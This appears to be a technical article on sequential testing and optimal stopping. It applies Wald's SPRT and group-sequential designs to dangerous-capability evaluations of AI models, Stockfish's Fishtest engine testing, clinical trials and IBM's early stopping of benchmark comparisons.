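This depends heavily on the assumption that a capable model succeeds half the time. If it succeeds in only 5% of trials, each failure multiplies the odds that the model is capable by 0.95, so it takes 45 failures to reduce them tenfold. At the original cost of 1 per trial, the evaluator then does best to restrict the model without testing, whether a wrong clearance costs 100 or 1,000. If the cost falls to 0.1 per trial, testing is worthwhile again, and the best rule clears the model after 49 failures when a wrong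 clearance costs 100 and after 95 when it costs 1,000.

### Looking more than one trial ahead

Skipping backward induction and asking only whether the next trial is worth running by itself can give the wrong answer. *Retaining Repair Hypotheses for Cost-Aware Execution* (2026), a paper on choosing tests before acting, explains why. Even an informative test has no value for the decision if the same action would be best whatever the result. But several tests can be worth running together even when none is worth running alone.

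The worked example behaves this way if the prior is 50%. Restricting the model at once then has an expected loss of 10. Restriction would still be the better choice after one or two failures, so running only one or two trials would add to the expected loss without changing the decision. An evaluator who looked only one trial ahead would therefore never start testing. After a third failure, however, clearance would be the better choice. The best plan is to continue until the model succeeds once or fails six times in a row, which has an expected loss of 4.8.

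### Why the best rule is an SPRT

With the losses in the example, the evaluator should keep testing while the probability that the model is capable is between 2% and about 83%. Below that range, the evaluator should stop and clear the model, and above it, stop and restrict the model. The prior affects where the test starts within this range, but not the limits themselves. A prior of 50% therefore requires two more failures than a prior of 20% to bring the odds down to the same 1 to 64.

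Ferguson's textbook chapter *Applications. Markov Models* proves that the best rule always has this form for two simple hypotheses, meaning that each specifies an exact success rate. Let V(p) be the lowest expected loss the evaluator can achieve from now on when the probability that the model is capable is p. Earlier trials affect V only through p, because their cost is already spent.

Suppose someone tosses a coin to choose between two values of p. An evaluator who sees the result can do at least as well as one who doesn't, because the first evaluator can ignore it. So the average of V at the two values is never higher than V at their average. V is therefore concave, meaning that a straight line joining two points on its graph never rises above the graph.

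Clearing the model at once has an expected loss of 100p, a straight line through zero, and V can't be higher than this line. If clearing is the best choice at some probability, V meets the line both there and at zero. Because V is concave, it must also stay on the line in between, so clearing is best at every lower probability too. By the same argument starting from a probability of one, if restriction is best at some probability, it is best at every higher one. Testing can be worthwhile only in a single range between those where clearing and restriction are best.

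The evaluator multiplies the prior odds by the likelihood ratio to get the current odds. Stopping when the probability reaches one of two fixed limits is therefore equivalent to stopping when the likelihood ratio reaches one of two fixed limits, which is the rule in Wald's test.

*Bayes and Minimax Solutions of Sequential Decision Problems* (Blackwell, Arrow and Girshick, 1949) treated the general problem of choosing among several actions when each further observation has a cost. It gave explicit solutions for two actions and a constant cost per observation. According to the textbook chapter *Stopping*, the paper dealt with some limitations of Wald's proof that the SPRT is optimal, and its method of backward induction became the basis for dynamic programming, a general technique for solving decisions made in stages.

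The theorem that the SPRT needs the fewest trials on average for its error rates is stated without priors or losses, but the MIT lecture notes *Proof of optimality of the SPRT* (2003) use both to prove it. The proof finds a prior and losses for which a given SPRT minimizes expected loss. A test with error rates as low and fewer trials on average would have a lower expected loss, so no such test can exist.

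The simple form requires that there be only two hypotheses. If a capable model might succeed at any rate from 5% to 90%, a single probability no longer summarizes the evidence, and the best stopping limits can change as the test goes on. Backward induction still works in principle, but the evaluator has to calculate values for many more states.

### Choosing which evidence to buy

The evaluator in the example had one source of evidence and only had to decide when to stop. An evaluator who has to judge whether a model's answer is correct may have a dozen other models to ask, with different prices, speeds and error rates. *Sequential Sampling for Binary Classification* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2026) studies which models to ask and in what order.

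Li and colleagues assume that the truth is one of two answers, A or B. Each model has a price per query, an average delay and two accuracies, one for when A is true and one for when B is true. These accuracies can differ widely, since a judge may catch nearly every wrong solution but also reject many right ones. The tester updates the probability of each answer after every query and stops when the chance of error falls below a chosen limit. This limit replaces the price that the worked example put on error. The tester aims to minimise the money spent plus a penalty for waiting.

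They prove that the exactly optimal policy may have to use every available model. But a much simpler policy uses at most two models, and the ratio of its cost to the lowest possible cost approaches one as the error limit approaches zero. For each possible answer, A or B, the tester picks in advance a specialist, which is the model that supplies evidence for that answer at the lowest cost when the answer is true, counting both price and delay. The tester then queries the A specialist whenever A is more probable and the B specialist otherwise.

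Using a second model can greatly reduce the cost of testing. In one example, two models have the same price and delay, but each is suited to a different answer and supplies five times as much evidence per query when that answer is true as when the other is. If the penalty for waiting is proportional to the delay, using only one model costs three times as much as switching between them. If one model is the cheapest source of evidence whichever answer is true, a second adds almost nothing.

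Li and colleagues also compare sequential querying with a plan that fixes the number of queries to each model beforehand. When each response is only weakly informative, the cost of the best fixed plan approaches four times that of sequential querying as the error limit becomes stricter. The fixed plan costs more because it must include enough queries to outlast an unlucky run, and it uses all of them every time. The ratio rises slowly. By the standard formulas for weak evidence, it is about 2 with error limits of 5%, 2.8 with limits of 0.1% and only 3.3 with limits of one in a million.

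To test a two-model policy, researchers measured 18 language models on 1,084 university-level mathematics problems, each with a proposed solution to judge right or wrong. In simulations based on the measured accuracies, prices and delays, the policy mostly came within a few per cent of a near-optimal benchmark when error limits were strict and the waiting penalty was proportional to the delay.

The simulations drew every response independently, even when the same model judged the same solution several times. A real model's repeated verdicts are unlikely to be independent, so the results don't show how well the policy would work on live queries.

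### When to pay for a human score

Human experts are often the most reliable scorers and the most expensive. Ham, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI-Powered Hypothesis Testing*, consider a tester who wants to know which of two levels, a lower or a higher one, matches the share of items with some property, such as responses that break a safety policy. They assume a human scorer is always right, while an AI scorer is cheap but makes mistakes. For each item, the tester can ask the AI, ask a human, or ask the AI first and then decide whether a human should check its score.

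SCALE extends the sequential probability ratio test by weighting each score by how reliable it is. The tester chooses the number of items in advance and, if the items run out before the likelihood ratio reaches a stopping threshold, uses a fixed-sample test to decide. The calculation accounts for both stages, so the overall error rates stay within their limits.

A human check is most useful where the AI's score leaves the most doubt. In one set of simulations, the AI is right 80% of the time, and the share of items that should be flagged is either 10% or 20%. With those values, checking an item the AI flagged gives roughly five to seven times as much evidence about that share as checking one it passed.

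With 1% error limits and a cost of 1 to obtain an item and 1 for an AI score, the saving depends on the price of human scoring.

| Cost of a human score | Saving over the cheaper of human-only and AI-only testing |
|---|---|
| 2 | none |
| 5 | 20% |
| 10 | 36% |
| 20 | 21% |
| 50 | none |

When human scores are cheap, the tester may as well use them throughout. When they are very expensive, it is better to rely on the AI scorer and collect more items. At a human cost of 10, tightening the error limits to 0.01% raises the saving to 39%. These figures assume the tester already knows the AI scorer's error rates. Otherwise, the tester needs a pilot sample scored by both humans and the AI, which adds to the cost.

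### Cheap screens before costly studies

Developers face a similar choice between whole assessments. An automated benchmark takes days, while a study of whether novices can carry out a dangerous procedure with a model's help needs participants, experts and a laboratory.

With the original prior and losses, suppose a full study costs 8 and always finds the truth, while a screen costs 1 and flags 90% of capable models and 20% of incapable ones. If the developer studies only flagged models and clears the rest, the expected loss is 5.7, compared with 8 for going straight to the study. A model that passes the screen still has a 3% chance of being capable, so if a wrong clearance instead costs 1,000, clearing that model has an expected loss of 30, which exceeds the study's cost of 8. The developer should then skip the screen, because it would run the study whatever the screen found.

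The last stage of testing can also cost more than it is worth. *Optimal Stopping in Sequential Clinical Prediction* (2026) analyses heart-disease data in three stages: resting measurements, an exercise test, and then imaging and invasive tests. The third stage makes predictions more accurate, but it reduces the expected loss from wrong decisions by only 0.008 and costs 0.04. At these illustrative costs, the doctor should stop after the exercise test.

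*Frontier Capability Assessments*, from the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body for frontier developers, describes a staged approach. The first stage compares a new model with earlier ones, mostly on automated benchmarks, and may begin with a subset of the questions. Models expected to stay well below the frontier typically skip the full assessment. If a model comes close to a concerning level of capability, developers test whether it can overcome particular obstacles to causing harm, which takes a few days to a couple of weeks. The last and most expensive stage simulates a large part of an attack. In practice, the stages may overlap or run in parallel.

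The Frontier Model Forum notes that developers may send too many models on for further testing, because missing a dangerous capability is worse than running an unnecessary assessment. Many developers may also decide in advance how large a performance gain triggers a fuller assessment. This reasoning resembles the cost calculation, but the document doesn't estimate the losses from either error or give a numerical stopping rule, such as a probability of danger below which testing can end. It describes practice across the industry, so an individual company could still have such a rule.

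The staging of assessments in developers' policies can also change. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* had separate sections for a preliminary and a comprehensive assessment. Version 3.1 (2026) no longer lists them and has a section on risk reports instead.

### Disputed priors and losses

Nobody knows the probability that an untested model can help build a weapon, and people disagree about how to weigh the harm if it can. Choosing a conventional sample size without specifying priors or losses may therefore seem safer.

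Any sample size implies a cost for wrongly clearing a model, even if the evaluator never states one. The rule from the previous section clears a model after 59 straight failures, where a capable model succeeds 5% of the time. If the prior probability that the model is capable is 20%, and an incapable model never succeeds, 59 is the best number of trials only if a wrong clearance costs about 1,600 times as much as a trial. At $200 a trial, that is $320,000, which is very little for the release of a dangerous model. If the prior is 1%, the implied loss is about $8 million. An evaluator who thinks these figures are too low has a reason to run more trials, or to look for a test in which capable models succeed more often.

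Disagreement about the prior sometimes has little effect. When a capable model succeeds half the time, moving the prior from 20% to 50% adds two trials. But with a prior of 1% and the original losses, the best rule is to clear the model without testing, because the probability is already below the 2% limit. A developer that chose its own prior could use this to justify skipping the test. The developer also pays for the trials and bears the delay, while other people would bear much of the harm from a wrong clearance, so it may give that harm less weight than they would.

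An evaluator can give error guarantees that don't depend on a disputed prior or disputed losses. Ham and colleagues need no prior, because they set limits on both error rates and minimise the expected cost under whichever hypothesis makes it higher. An evaluator can also use a prior and losses to choose the length of the test, then publish the error rates of the resulting rule. The four-failure rule clears 6.25% of models that succeed half the time, whatever the prior. A regulator who thinks that is too many can require a fifth failure, which halves the figure to about 3%.

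## Chess engine testing at Stockfish

Stockfish is a free chess engine. For most proposed changes, its volunteer developers use a version of Wald's test to decide whether to accept them. The tests run on Fishtest, a network of volunteers' computers that started in early 2013. *Beta for Stockfish distributed testing*, by Oster, Linscott and lucasart, describes a trial version in which up to six computers had played over 400,000 games. By July 2024 the Chess Programming Wiki listed 2,226 testers and 363 developers. For Stockfish 15, released in 2022, the developers reported testing nearly 13,000 changes and keeping the best 200, with roughly a billion games played in a year. In 2023 they reported that Fishtest could use tens of thousands of processor cores.

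According to Stockfish's *Welcome to Fishtest*, a volunteer's computer downloads the code for the current engine and the changed version, compiles both, plays them against each other and uploads the results. The server combines results from all the computers and stops the test when they are conclusive. It also checks for computers whose results differ suspiciously from the rest.

### Elo differences and the two hypotheses

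Chess players measure differences in strength in Elo points. *Do programming languages still matter to your AI coding agent teammate?* (2026), which measures chess engines written by AI coding agents, gives the usual formula:

Elo difference = −400 × log₁₀(1/s − 1)

Here s is the share of points an engine scores, counting a draw as half a point. A score of 50% corresponds to a difference of 0 Elo, 50.29% to 2 Elo and 64% to 100 Elo. If one engine wins every game, the formula gives no finite difference, and we can conclude only that the gap is large.

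A typical Fishtest test compares the hypothesis that a change is worth 0 Elo with the hypothesis that it is worth 2 Elo. Chess programmers call these two values the bounds. With both error rates at 5%, the change passes if the log likelihood ratio reaches +2.94 and fails if it reaches −2.94. These are the same limits as in the earlier example of a dangerous capability.

Simplifications, which remove code, have lower bounds because simpler code is worth having even if the engine gets no stronger. The Chess Programming Wiki's *Sequential Probability Ratio Test* lists the values below, and Stockfish still used them to test changes it accepted in 2026.

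| Test | Bounds for a change meant to gain strength | Bounds for a simplification |
|---|---|---|
| Fast games | 0 and 2 | −1.75 and 0.25 |
| Slow games | 0.5 and 2.5 | −1.75 and 0.25 |

### One change from first game to decision

In February 2026 a developer proposed that Stockfish use null-move pruning, a shortcut for discarding unpromising lines of play, more often when its position is improving. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260228-1058* (2026) reproduces the test records. In the fast test, the changed version played 89,472 games against the current one. It won 23,291, lost 22,895 and drew 43,286, a score of 50.22%, and the log likelihood ratio reached 2.94. The change then advanced to a slow test, which it passed after another 95,880 games.

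The record also groups the games into pairs. Chess engines usually start test games from a book of opening positions, and the two versions play each opening twice, swapping colours in between. The changed version can score from zero to two points in each pair.

| Result of the pair | Points | Fast test | Slow test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two losses | 0 | 317 | 55 |
| A loss and a draw | ½ | 10,389 | 10,259 |
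| Two draws, or a win and a loss | 1 | 22,942 | 26,880 |
| A win and a draw | 1½ | 10,757 | 10,684 |
| Two wins | 2 | 331 | 62 |

### Why Fishtest scores games in pairs

Strong engines draw so often from balanced positions that their testers prefer openings that favour one side. In these openings, each version tends to do better when it has the favoured side. These results are weak evidence of which version is stronger, and they mostly cancel out when the two versions play the same opening again with sides swapped.

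The changed version won 26% of its games in the fast test. If the two games of a pair were independent, it would have won both in about 3,000 pairs, but it did so in only 331. Counting wins, draws and losses game by game ignores how results within a pair tend to offset each other, and makes the results look about twice as noisy as they are. Scored that way, the same games would have brought the log likelihood ratio to only about 1.5, and the test would have needed roughly twice as many games to pass.

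Chess programmers saw the same effect on a smaller scale when they tried both methods on one match. In *sprt tourney manager*, Michel calculated a log likelihood ratio of just 1.02 from the wins, draws and losses in 770 games, although the five-outcome version of the test had already stopped.

The results of the two chess games in a pair tend to offset each other, so a test that ignores the dependence between them uses more games than it needs. It doesn't raise the false positive rate, as ignoring dependence did in the earlier example of 20 items tried five times each.

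### Normalised Elo

A given improvement in play produces a smaller Elo difference when more games are drawn, but the results also vary less, so a small difference is easier to detect. Fishtest therefore states its bounds in normalised Elo, which divides the advantage in score by the random variation per game. With balanced openings, normalised Elo is approximately the ordinary Elo difference divided by √(1 − d), where d is the share of games drawn. Two points of normalised Elo equal about 1.4 ordinary points if half the games are drawn and 0.6 if 90% are.

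In the fast test above, the noise after pairing was low enough that 2 normalised points corresponded to only about 1 ordinary point. The test therefore had to distinguish a score of 50.15% from one of 50%. The changed version's lead was 1.5 Elo on the ordinary scale and 3.0 on the normalised one.

According to Stockfish's *Statistical Methods and Algorithms in Fishtest*, this scale has the advantage that a test's expected length depends on its bounds and not on the draw rate or the opening book. With bounds of 0 and 2, the standard approximation gives an average of about 160,000 games if the change is worth exactly 0 or 2, and about 262,000 if it is worth 1, the hardest case. A fixed-sample test with the same error rates would always need about 327,000 games.

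The number of games a test needs is inversely proportional to the square of the gap between its bounds. The Chess Programming Wiki suggests bounds of 0 and 10 for most engines, which need only about a twenty-fifth as many games as 0 and 2. Weaker engines can use wide bounds because their developers can still find large improvements. In *sprt and margin of error*, Ajedrecista and Linscott discuss a tester who applied Fishtest's early bounds, −1.5 and 4.5 on an older scale, to two copies of another engine, Komodo, one searching eight half-moves ahead and the other seven. Linscott replied that Fishtest's bounds were meant for small improvements, and that a tester expecting a gain of 60 or 70 Elo would probably choose others.

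Even with wide bounds, a very short test may end without a verdict. The study of engines written by AI agents used bounds of −50 and 50, with at most 30 games per pair of engines. If no games are drawn, one engine has to get 11 wins ahead for the test to reach a verdict, and two equal engines would reach the 30-game limit without one about nine times in ten.

### The generalised SPRT

Wald's test requires the exact probability of every outcome under each hypothesis. Fishtest's bounds don't determine these probabilities, because a change worth 0 Elo could draw every game or win and lose equally often. The generalised SPRT estimates them from the data. For each bound, the server finds the five outcome probabilities that best fit the results while agreeing with that bound. The likelihood ratio compares the two fits.

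In the February test, a pair won by 1½ to ½ added about 0.011 to the log likelihood ratio, and a pair won 2–0 added about 0.022. Losses subtracted the same amounts. The changed version had 368 more narrow wins than narrow losses and 14 more double wins than double losses, which together added about 4.4. Each pair also subtracted a small amount, because a change worth 2 Elo should score slightly better than even. These subtractions totaled about 1.5 over 44,736 pairs, leaving the ratio at its upper limit.

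The error rates are approximate because Wald's argument requires hypotheses that don't depend on the results. In the generalised test, the pair of best fits changes with the results, so the argument no longer puts a strict limit on the error. Stockfish's account of its methods cites a proof that the generalised test behaves like Wald's as the error probabilities approach zero, whether or not the Elo differences are small. A limit of 5% is not close to zero, but a typical test has tens of thousands of pairs from which to estimate the five probabilities, and Stockfish has checked many of its formulas by simulation. The approximation would be less safe for an evaluator with 30 trials.

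### Fast games, then slow ones

Stockfish's *Contributor Guidelines* require most changes to pass two tests, one fast and one slow. Each side has 10 seconds plus a tenth of a second per move in the fast test, and six times as long in the slow test. On one processor core, a fast game takes about half a minute and a slow one about three minutes, according to the *Fishtest faq*. The February change therefore used about 750 core-hours in the fast test and 4,800 in the slow one.

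Each test uses new games, so a change that passed the fast test by luck would need luck again to pass the slow one. The table gives the chance of passing under the standard approximation, assuming the change is worth the same at both speeds.

| True value (normalised Elo) | Passes fast test | Passes slow test | Passes both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 1.2% | 0.06% |
| 1 | 50% | 19% | 9% |
| 2 | 95% | 81% | 77% |
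| 3 | 99.7% | 99% | 99% |

Requiring a change to pass both tests lowers the chance of accepting a worthless one from one in 20 with the fast test alone to about one in 1,700. If all 13,000 changes tested for Stockfish 15 had been worthless and these bounds had been used, about eight would have passed both tests, compared with 650 for the fast test alone. However, Stockfish also misses more small improvements, including 23% of those worth 2 points. Running the fast test first saves computing, because 95% of worthless changes never reach the slow test. On average, two-stage testing of a worthless change takes less than a third of the computing needed to test it only with slow games.

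However, a change can be worth more in slow games than in fast ones. In August 2026 the developers tried a new neural network for judging positions that was more accurate but slower. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260819-1620* (2026) records that it failed a fast test with the bounds for simplifications after 376,800 games. The network then passed a version of that test that discounted its slowness, along with two tests at longer time controls, and Stockfish accepted it. That may well have been right, but the error rates in the table don't apply when developers can order further tests after a failure.

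The bounds for simplifications are far more lenient. A simplification that doesn't affect strength passes each test about 90% of the time and both tests about 81% of the time. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260208-1422* (2026) shows that one simplification passed its fast test in February 2026 after 517,472 games, even though it lost 304 more games than it won. Its estimated effect on strength was about −0.4 normalised points, which is closer to the upper bound of 0.25 than to the lower bound of −1.75.

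Developers could therefore get a worthless change accepted by presenting it as a simplification. The guidelines require prior approval for most other uses of these bounds, but mistakes still happen. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260519-1641* (2026) describes a change that Stockfish removed in May 2026 after finding that the two test results cited for it came from different versions of the code. The accepted version had passed only the slow test, which used the wrong bounds. The change should have been required to show a gain in strength.

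### Trying the same idea again

A developer whose idea fails can adjust a number and submit it again, and each attempt is another chance to pass by luck. If the idea is worthless, five attempts give it a 23% chance of passing the fast test at least once. The chance of passing both tests in at least one attempt is about 0.3%, which is low but five times the chance for a single attempt.

Combining failed changes is another way of retrying them. Two tweaks that each narrowly failed may pass as a bundle, perhaps because both were slightly helpful and their combined effect is easier to detect. But bundling also creates many new chances to pass by luck, since ten failed tweaks can form 1,013 different bundles. Stockfish allows at most two changes per bundle, which reduces the number to 45, and accepts only trivial changes, such as new values for constants.

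Under this rule, Fishtest still applies the same limits of ±2.94 to a bundle or a fifth attempt as to a first, without a statistical correction. Applying Bonferroni's correction across all the attempts would be stricter but would make tests longer.

### Reading a gain from a test that stopped on success

A test that stops on success tends to exaggerate the gain, and the size of this effect can be calculated for Fishtest's rule. When a change passes with bounds of 0 and 2, its apparent gain in normalised Elo is about 1 + 178,000/n, where n is the number of games. This gives 3.0 for the February change. A change that passed after 30,000 games would appear to be worth 6.9, and even a worthless change that passed would appear to be worth at least 1.

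A change truly worth 2 points shows an average gain of about 2.7 when it passes. A worthless change that passes by luck shows the same average, because under the standard approximation its successful runs have the same distribution of lengths. Developers therefore can't use the apparent gain to tell the two apart.

Fishtest corrects the estimate by modelling the log likelihood ratio as a random walk that ends when it reaches a limit. The project runs separate regression tests to track the engine's overall progress and reports the results with a margin of error. According to the project, Stockfish 19, released in 2026, gained up to 44 Elo in tests against its predecessor and won more than three times as many game pairs as it lost.

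### What a general-purpose model lacks

Fishtest can detect an advantage of 0.15 percentage points because a fast game takes half a minute on a volunteer's computer, and the engines can keep playing new games for as long as necessary. By contrast, a long agent task is expensive to run even once, and a benchmark has a limited number of new questions.

The rules of chess also determine who won. Some tests of general-purpose models, such as multiple-choice questions or programming tasks with a set of checks to pass, have equally clear scores. But judging whether a model gave useful help with a dangerous procedure requires an expert or another model, and either can be wrong. Running more trials doesn't remove an error the scorer makes consistently.

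Fishtest tests only whether one version of an engine beats another at a given speed. Even that narrow comparison can give different results in fast and slow games, as it did for the new network. An assessment of a general-purpose model covers many capabilities, and the result for each can depend on the prompt, the tools and the time allowed. Assessors often have to compare the model with a fixed threshold instead of an earlier version.

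Paired comparison carries over when an evaluator wants to know which of two models is better. Both can attempt the same items, so differences in difficulty largely cancel out, as differences between openings do in chess. But mistakes are harder to undo than in Stockfish, which can remove a bad change, as it did in May 2026, because a developer can't take back the weights of a dangerous model once it has published them.

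## Interim looks from clinical trials, applied to benchmark comparisons at IBM

Fishtest can update its likelihood ratio as each batch of games arrives. Clinical trial researchers can't analyze their data as often, because patients join over months or years, staff have to track down missing records and check the data before each analysis, and an independent committee then has to meet to review the results. SISCER's *Interim Monitoring*, a set of lecture slides from the University of Washington, describes committees of three to nine outside experts who typically meet once or twice a year. They can recommend stopping a trial if the treatment clearly works, if it does harm, or if the trial is unlikely to give a useful answer.

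Statisticians developed group-sequential designs for clinical trials. In these designs, researchers test the data at several planned points, using a stricter threshold each time than they would for a single test. Arviv and colleagues at IBM Research have applied one to AI benchmarks, where evaluators tend to run items in batches.

### Thresholds for five looks

Researchers usually state these thresholds as values of z, the distance between the observed result and the null hypothesis in standard errors (the typical size of chance variation in the result). A single two-sided test at the 5% level rejects the null hypothesis if z is above 1.96 or below -1.96. In 1977 Stuart Pocock proposed raising this threshold by the same amount at every look. Two years later Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming proposed a threshold that starts very high and falls in proportion to 1/√i, where i is 1 at the first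 look, 2 at the second, and so on.

The table applies both designs to the example from the first section, where an evaluator has 100 trials and wants to know whether a model succeeds more than half the time. The evaluator looks at the results after every 20 trials.

| Trials so far | Pocock: z | Pocock: passes needed | O'Brien–Fleming: z | O'Brien–Fleming: passes needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2.413 | 16 | 4.562 | impossible |
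| 40 | 2.413 | 28 | 3.226 | 31 |
| 60 | 2.413 | 40 | 2.634 | 41 |
| 80 | 2.413 | 51 | 2.281 | 51 |
| 100 | 2.413 | 63 | 2.040 | 61 |

A single two-sided test after 100 trials would need 60 passes. The O'Brien–Fleming thresholds require the same lead at every look, at least 10.2 passes above half. A model that passed all of its first 20 trials would be only 10 above half, so it would not reach the threshold.

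Pocock's design is much more likely to stop early than O'Brien–Fleming's. If the true difference is the size that the test has 90% power to detect, a Pocock test ends at the first look 21% of the time and by the third look 67% of the time, compared with 0.1% and 47% for O'Brien–Fleming. But a Pocock test must allow for more items in total, because its final threshold is higher.

| Design with five looks | Maximum items | Average if the planned difference is real | Average if there is no difference |
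|---|---|---|---|
| Pocock | 1,210 | 690 | 1,180 |
| O'Brien–Fleming | 1,030 | 750 | 1,020 |

Published figures for four looks are similar. In SAS's software manual *The SEQDESIGN Procedure*, a Pocock design has a maximum sample size 18% larger than the fixed design's, and an average sample size 16% larger when there is no effect. In an example from SISCER, a fixed design needs 165 patients per group, an O'Brien–Fleming design needs 168, and a Pocock design needs 195.

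Medical researchers have reasons besides sample size to prefer high early thresholds. The first results come from few patients, and staff may still be learning the protocol. According to SISCER, Pocock recommends against the 1977 design.

An older and simpler rule, from Haybittle and Peto, sets the z threshold at 3 for every interim look and 1.96 for the last. Under this rule, a treatment with a z of 2.8 at the fourth of five looks would not pass, but it would pass at the end if z then fell to 2.1, even though the newest data were unfavorable. The O'Brien–Fleming thresholds fall as steeply as possible without letting a treatment that failed one look pass the next on unfavorable data.

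### The Beta-Blocker Heart Attack Trial

One of the first large studies to use O'Brien–Fleming thresholds compared the drug propranolol with a placebo in 3,837 people who had recently had a heart attack. *Data and Safety Monitoring in the Beta-Blocker Heart Attack Trial*, by Friedman, DeMets and Hardy, describes how the trial's monitoring board reached a decision. The board first reviewed the data in May 1979 and planned further reviews about every six months until June 1982.

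By October 1979 z had passed 1.96, so a board that relied on the ordinary threshold could have stopped the study at its second review. The O'Brien–Fleming threshold for the second of seven looks is 3.86, and the study continued. In April 1981 z reached 2.34, just below that look's threshold of 2.44. A Norwegian trial of a similar drug, timolol, had just reported a clear fall in deaths, but the board recommended continuing. In October 1981 z was 2.82 against a threshold of 2.23, and the board voted to stop, nine months ahead of schedule. Mortality was 7.2% on propranolol and 9.8% on placebo.

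The vote was close even though the data had crossed the threshold. The threshold controlled the risk of a false positive, but the board still had to decide whether it had learned enough. Members who wanted to continue pointed out that patients would take the drug indefinitely but few had been followed for four years, and that doctors might find a shortened study less persuasive. In favor of stopping, patients had signed a consent form promising that the study would end as soon as the drug proved beneficial, and more follow-up would have added little precision for the first two years.

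### Spending the error rate

The original Pocock and O'Brien–Fleming designs require equally spaced looks and a number of looks fixed in advance, which committees often can't manage. In 1983 Gordon Lan and David DeMets proposed a more flexible method, alpha spending. Researchers choose a function that sets how much of the permitted false positive rate, α, they may have used by the time a fraction t of the planned data has arrived. The function rises from zero at t = 0 to α at t = 1. At each look, they calculate the threshold that uses exactly the amount newly available.

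For a one-sided rate of 2.5%, the most popular function is

error spent by t = 2 × [1 − Φ(2.241/√t)]

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. It gives thresholds close to O'Brien–Fleming's when the looks are evenly spaced. SISCER works through a study that will end at 200 deaths, with looks at irregular points.

| Deaths so far | Fraction of planned data | Error spent so far | z threshold |
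|---|---|---|---|
| 58 | 29% | 0.003% | 4.00 |
| 110 | 55% | 0.25% | 2.81 |
| 200 | 100% | 2.5% | 1.97 |

A function that imitates Pocock's design, α × ln[1 + (e − 1)t], would already have spent 1% by the first of these looks.

Alpha spending lets researchers add or move an interim look, but only for reasons unrelated to the results. The thresholds also depend on the planned total sample size. PANDA's *Group Sequential Design (GSD)*, guidance from the University of Sheffield, quotes the regulator's account of a study of the drug sabizabulin in hospitalised COVID-19 patients. The study had one interim look planned, after 150 patients. Ten days before that analysis, with 198 patients already enrolled, the planned total fell from 300 to 210. The same 150 patients went from 50% of the planned data to 71%, and the p-value threshold for stopping rose from 0.003 to 0.016. Both thresholds follow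 correctly from the spending function. A benchmark evaluator who shortened the planned test after seeing a promising result would also get a looser threshold, but it would be unjustified.

### Stopping for futility

Futility stopping ends a test because the remaining data are unlikely to produce the result sought. The usual measure is conditional power, the chance of a significant result at the end given the data so far and an assumption about the rest:

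conditional power = Φ([z√t + θ(1 − t) − c] / √(1 − t))

Here c is the final threshold and θ is the value of z that the researchers expect at the end if their assumption is right. In SISCER's example, a study of a hepatitis B drug had 44% of its data and a z of −0.36, slightly in favour of the standard treatment. The study still had a 25% chance of success if the remaining patients benefited as much as the researchers had hoped, but only a 0.2% chance if the drug had no effect. Committees commonly consider stopping when conditional power under the original assumption falls below 10% or 20%.

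*Group Sequential Design with Posterior and Posterior Predictive Probabilities* (Hagar, Golchi and Klein, 2025) describes a Bayesian version that needs fewer explicit assumptions about the future. It averages the chance of success over the effect sizes that remain plausible given the data and a prior.

Stopping for futility can't raise the false positive rate, because it only removes chances to declare success. It reduces power, but the loss is limited. If a test would miss a real effect 10% of the time without futility stopping, then stopping whenever conditional power falls to 20% raises that rate to at most 0.10/(1 − 0.20) = 12.5%, however often the researchers look. Because futility stopping also prevents some false positives, some designs lower the threshold for success slightly. The researchers then have to follow the futility rule, since ignoring it would push the false positive rate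 above its limit.

The calculation also assumes that the interim and final data measure the same thing. LUME-Lung 2, a lung cancer study, stopped for futility when conditional power was about 10%, yet its final analysis found a significant benefit. The interim analysis used the investigators' judgements of whether each cancer had progressed, while the final one used a central panel's judgements and included further follow-up. A benchmark could have the same problem if the decision to stop were based on a quick automatic scorer and the published score came from a more careful one.

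### The IBM experiments

Arviv and colleagues tested their method on 206 vision-language models, which answer questions about images. They used the models' past answers, published on the Open VLM Leaderboard and scored by Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model. This let them replay each evaluation and calculate how many items it could have skipped. The six datasets had between 951 and 7,299 items each, about 14,400 in all. A model's overall score is the plain average of its six dataset scores.

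To compare models A and B after N items, they calculate

z = (score of A − score of B) / √(σ²/N)

where σ² is a pooled estimate of the variance. They look first after 600 items and then after every further 100, using a Pocock threshold from gsDesign, a software package common in medical research. They chose Pocock's method for demonstration and note that others would work.

The variance term has to account for the correlation between the two models' scores, because both models answer the same items and their errors partly cancel. If σ² is the average variance of the two models' scores, the formula is right only when the correlation is 0.5. With a lower correlation, it would understate the noise and produce too many false positives. The variance term also has to account for the small datasets, which count as much as the large ones and so contribute most of the uncertainty in the overall score.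 Arviv and colleagues point this out and recommend enlarging the smallest and most variable datasets.

For a single model, the number of items needed depends on how precise the score has to be.

| Interval around the score | Share of items needed |
|---|---|
| ±3 points | 15% |
| ±2.5 points | 20% |
| ±2 points | 30% |
| ±1.5 points | about half |
| ±1.35 points | all |

The paper's headline saving of 80% comes from the second row. Its abstract gives the interval width as 2.5 points, but the interval extends 2.5 points on each side, so it is 5 points wide. Even the full benchmark can't give an interval only 2.5 points wide.

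To compare models in pairs, the IBM researchers drew 1,000 comparisons from the 50 best models and stopped each one when the difference became significant. When the models differed by more than 2 points, the method usually saved at least 60% of the items. When they differed by less than 1.2 points, it typically used the full set without finding a significant difference.

Three further experiments combined stopping rules. Ranking five strong models with a 2-point margin for ties used 60% of the items. Checking whether a new model beat an old one by at least 2 points used 63%. Discarding models that scored below 60 points, and measuring the rest to within ±2, used 30% and removed 86 of the 206 models. The paper reports that the last task used 50% without the discarding rule, which is hard to reconcile with its earlier figure of 30% for measuring every model to within ±2. If the earlier figure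 is right, the discarding rule saved little or nothing.

### What the thresholds cover

The six stopping rules do not all get the same protection from Pocock's threshold.

| Rule | Testing stops when | Does the threshold protect the conclusion? |
|---|---|---|
| Efficacy | one model is significantly better | yes |
| Equivalence | the difference is within a set margin | only if the whole adjusted interval is inside the margin |
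| Precision | the interval around a score is narrow enough | yes, more than necessary |
| Threshold crossing | a score is clearly above or below a set level | yes, if the adjusted interval excludes that level |
| Futility | a useful difference has become unlikely | against false positives, not against missed differences |
| Diminishing returns | more items would barely narrow the interval | yes |

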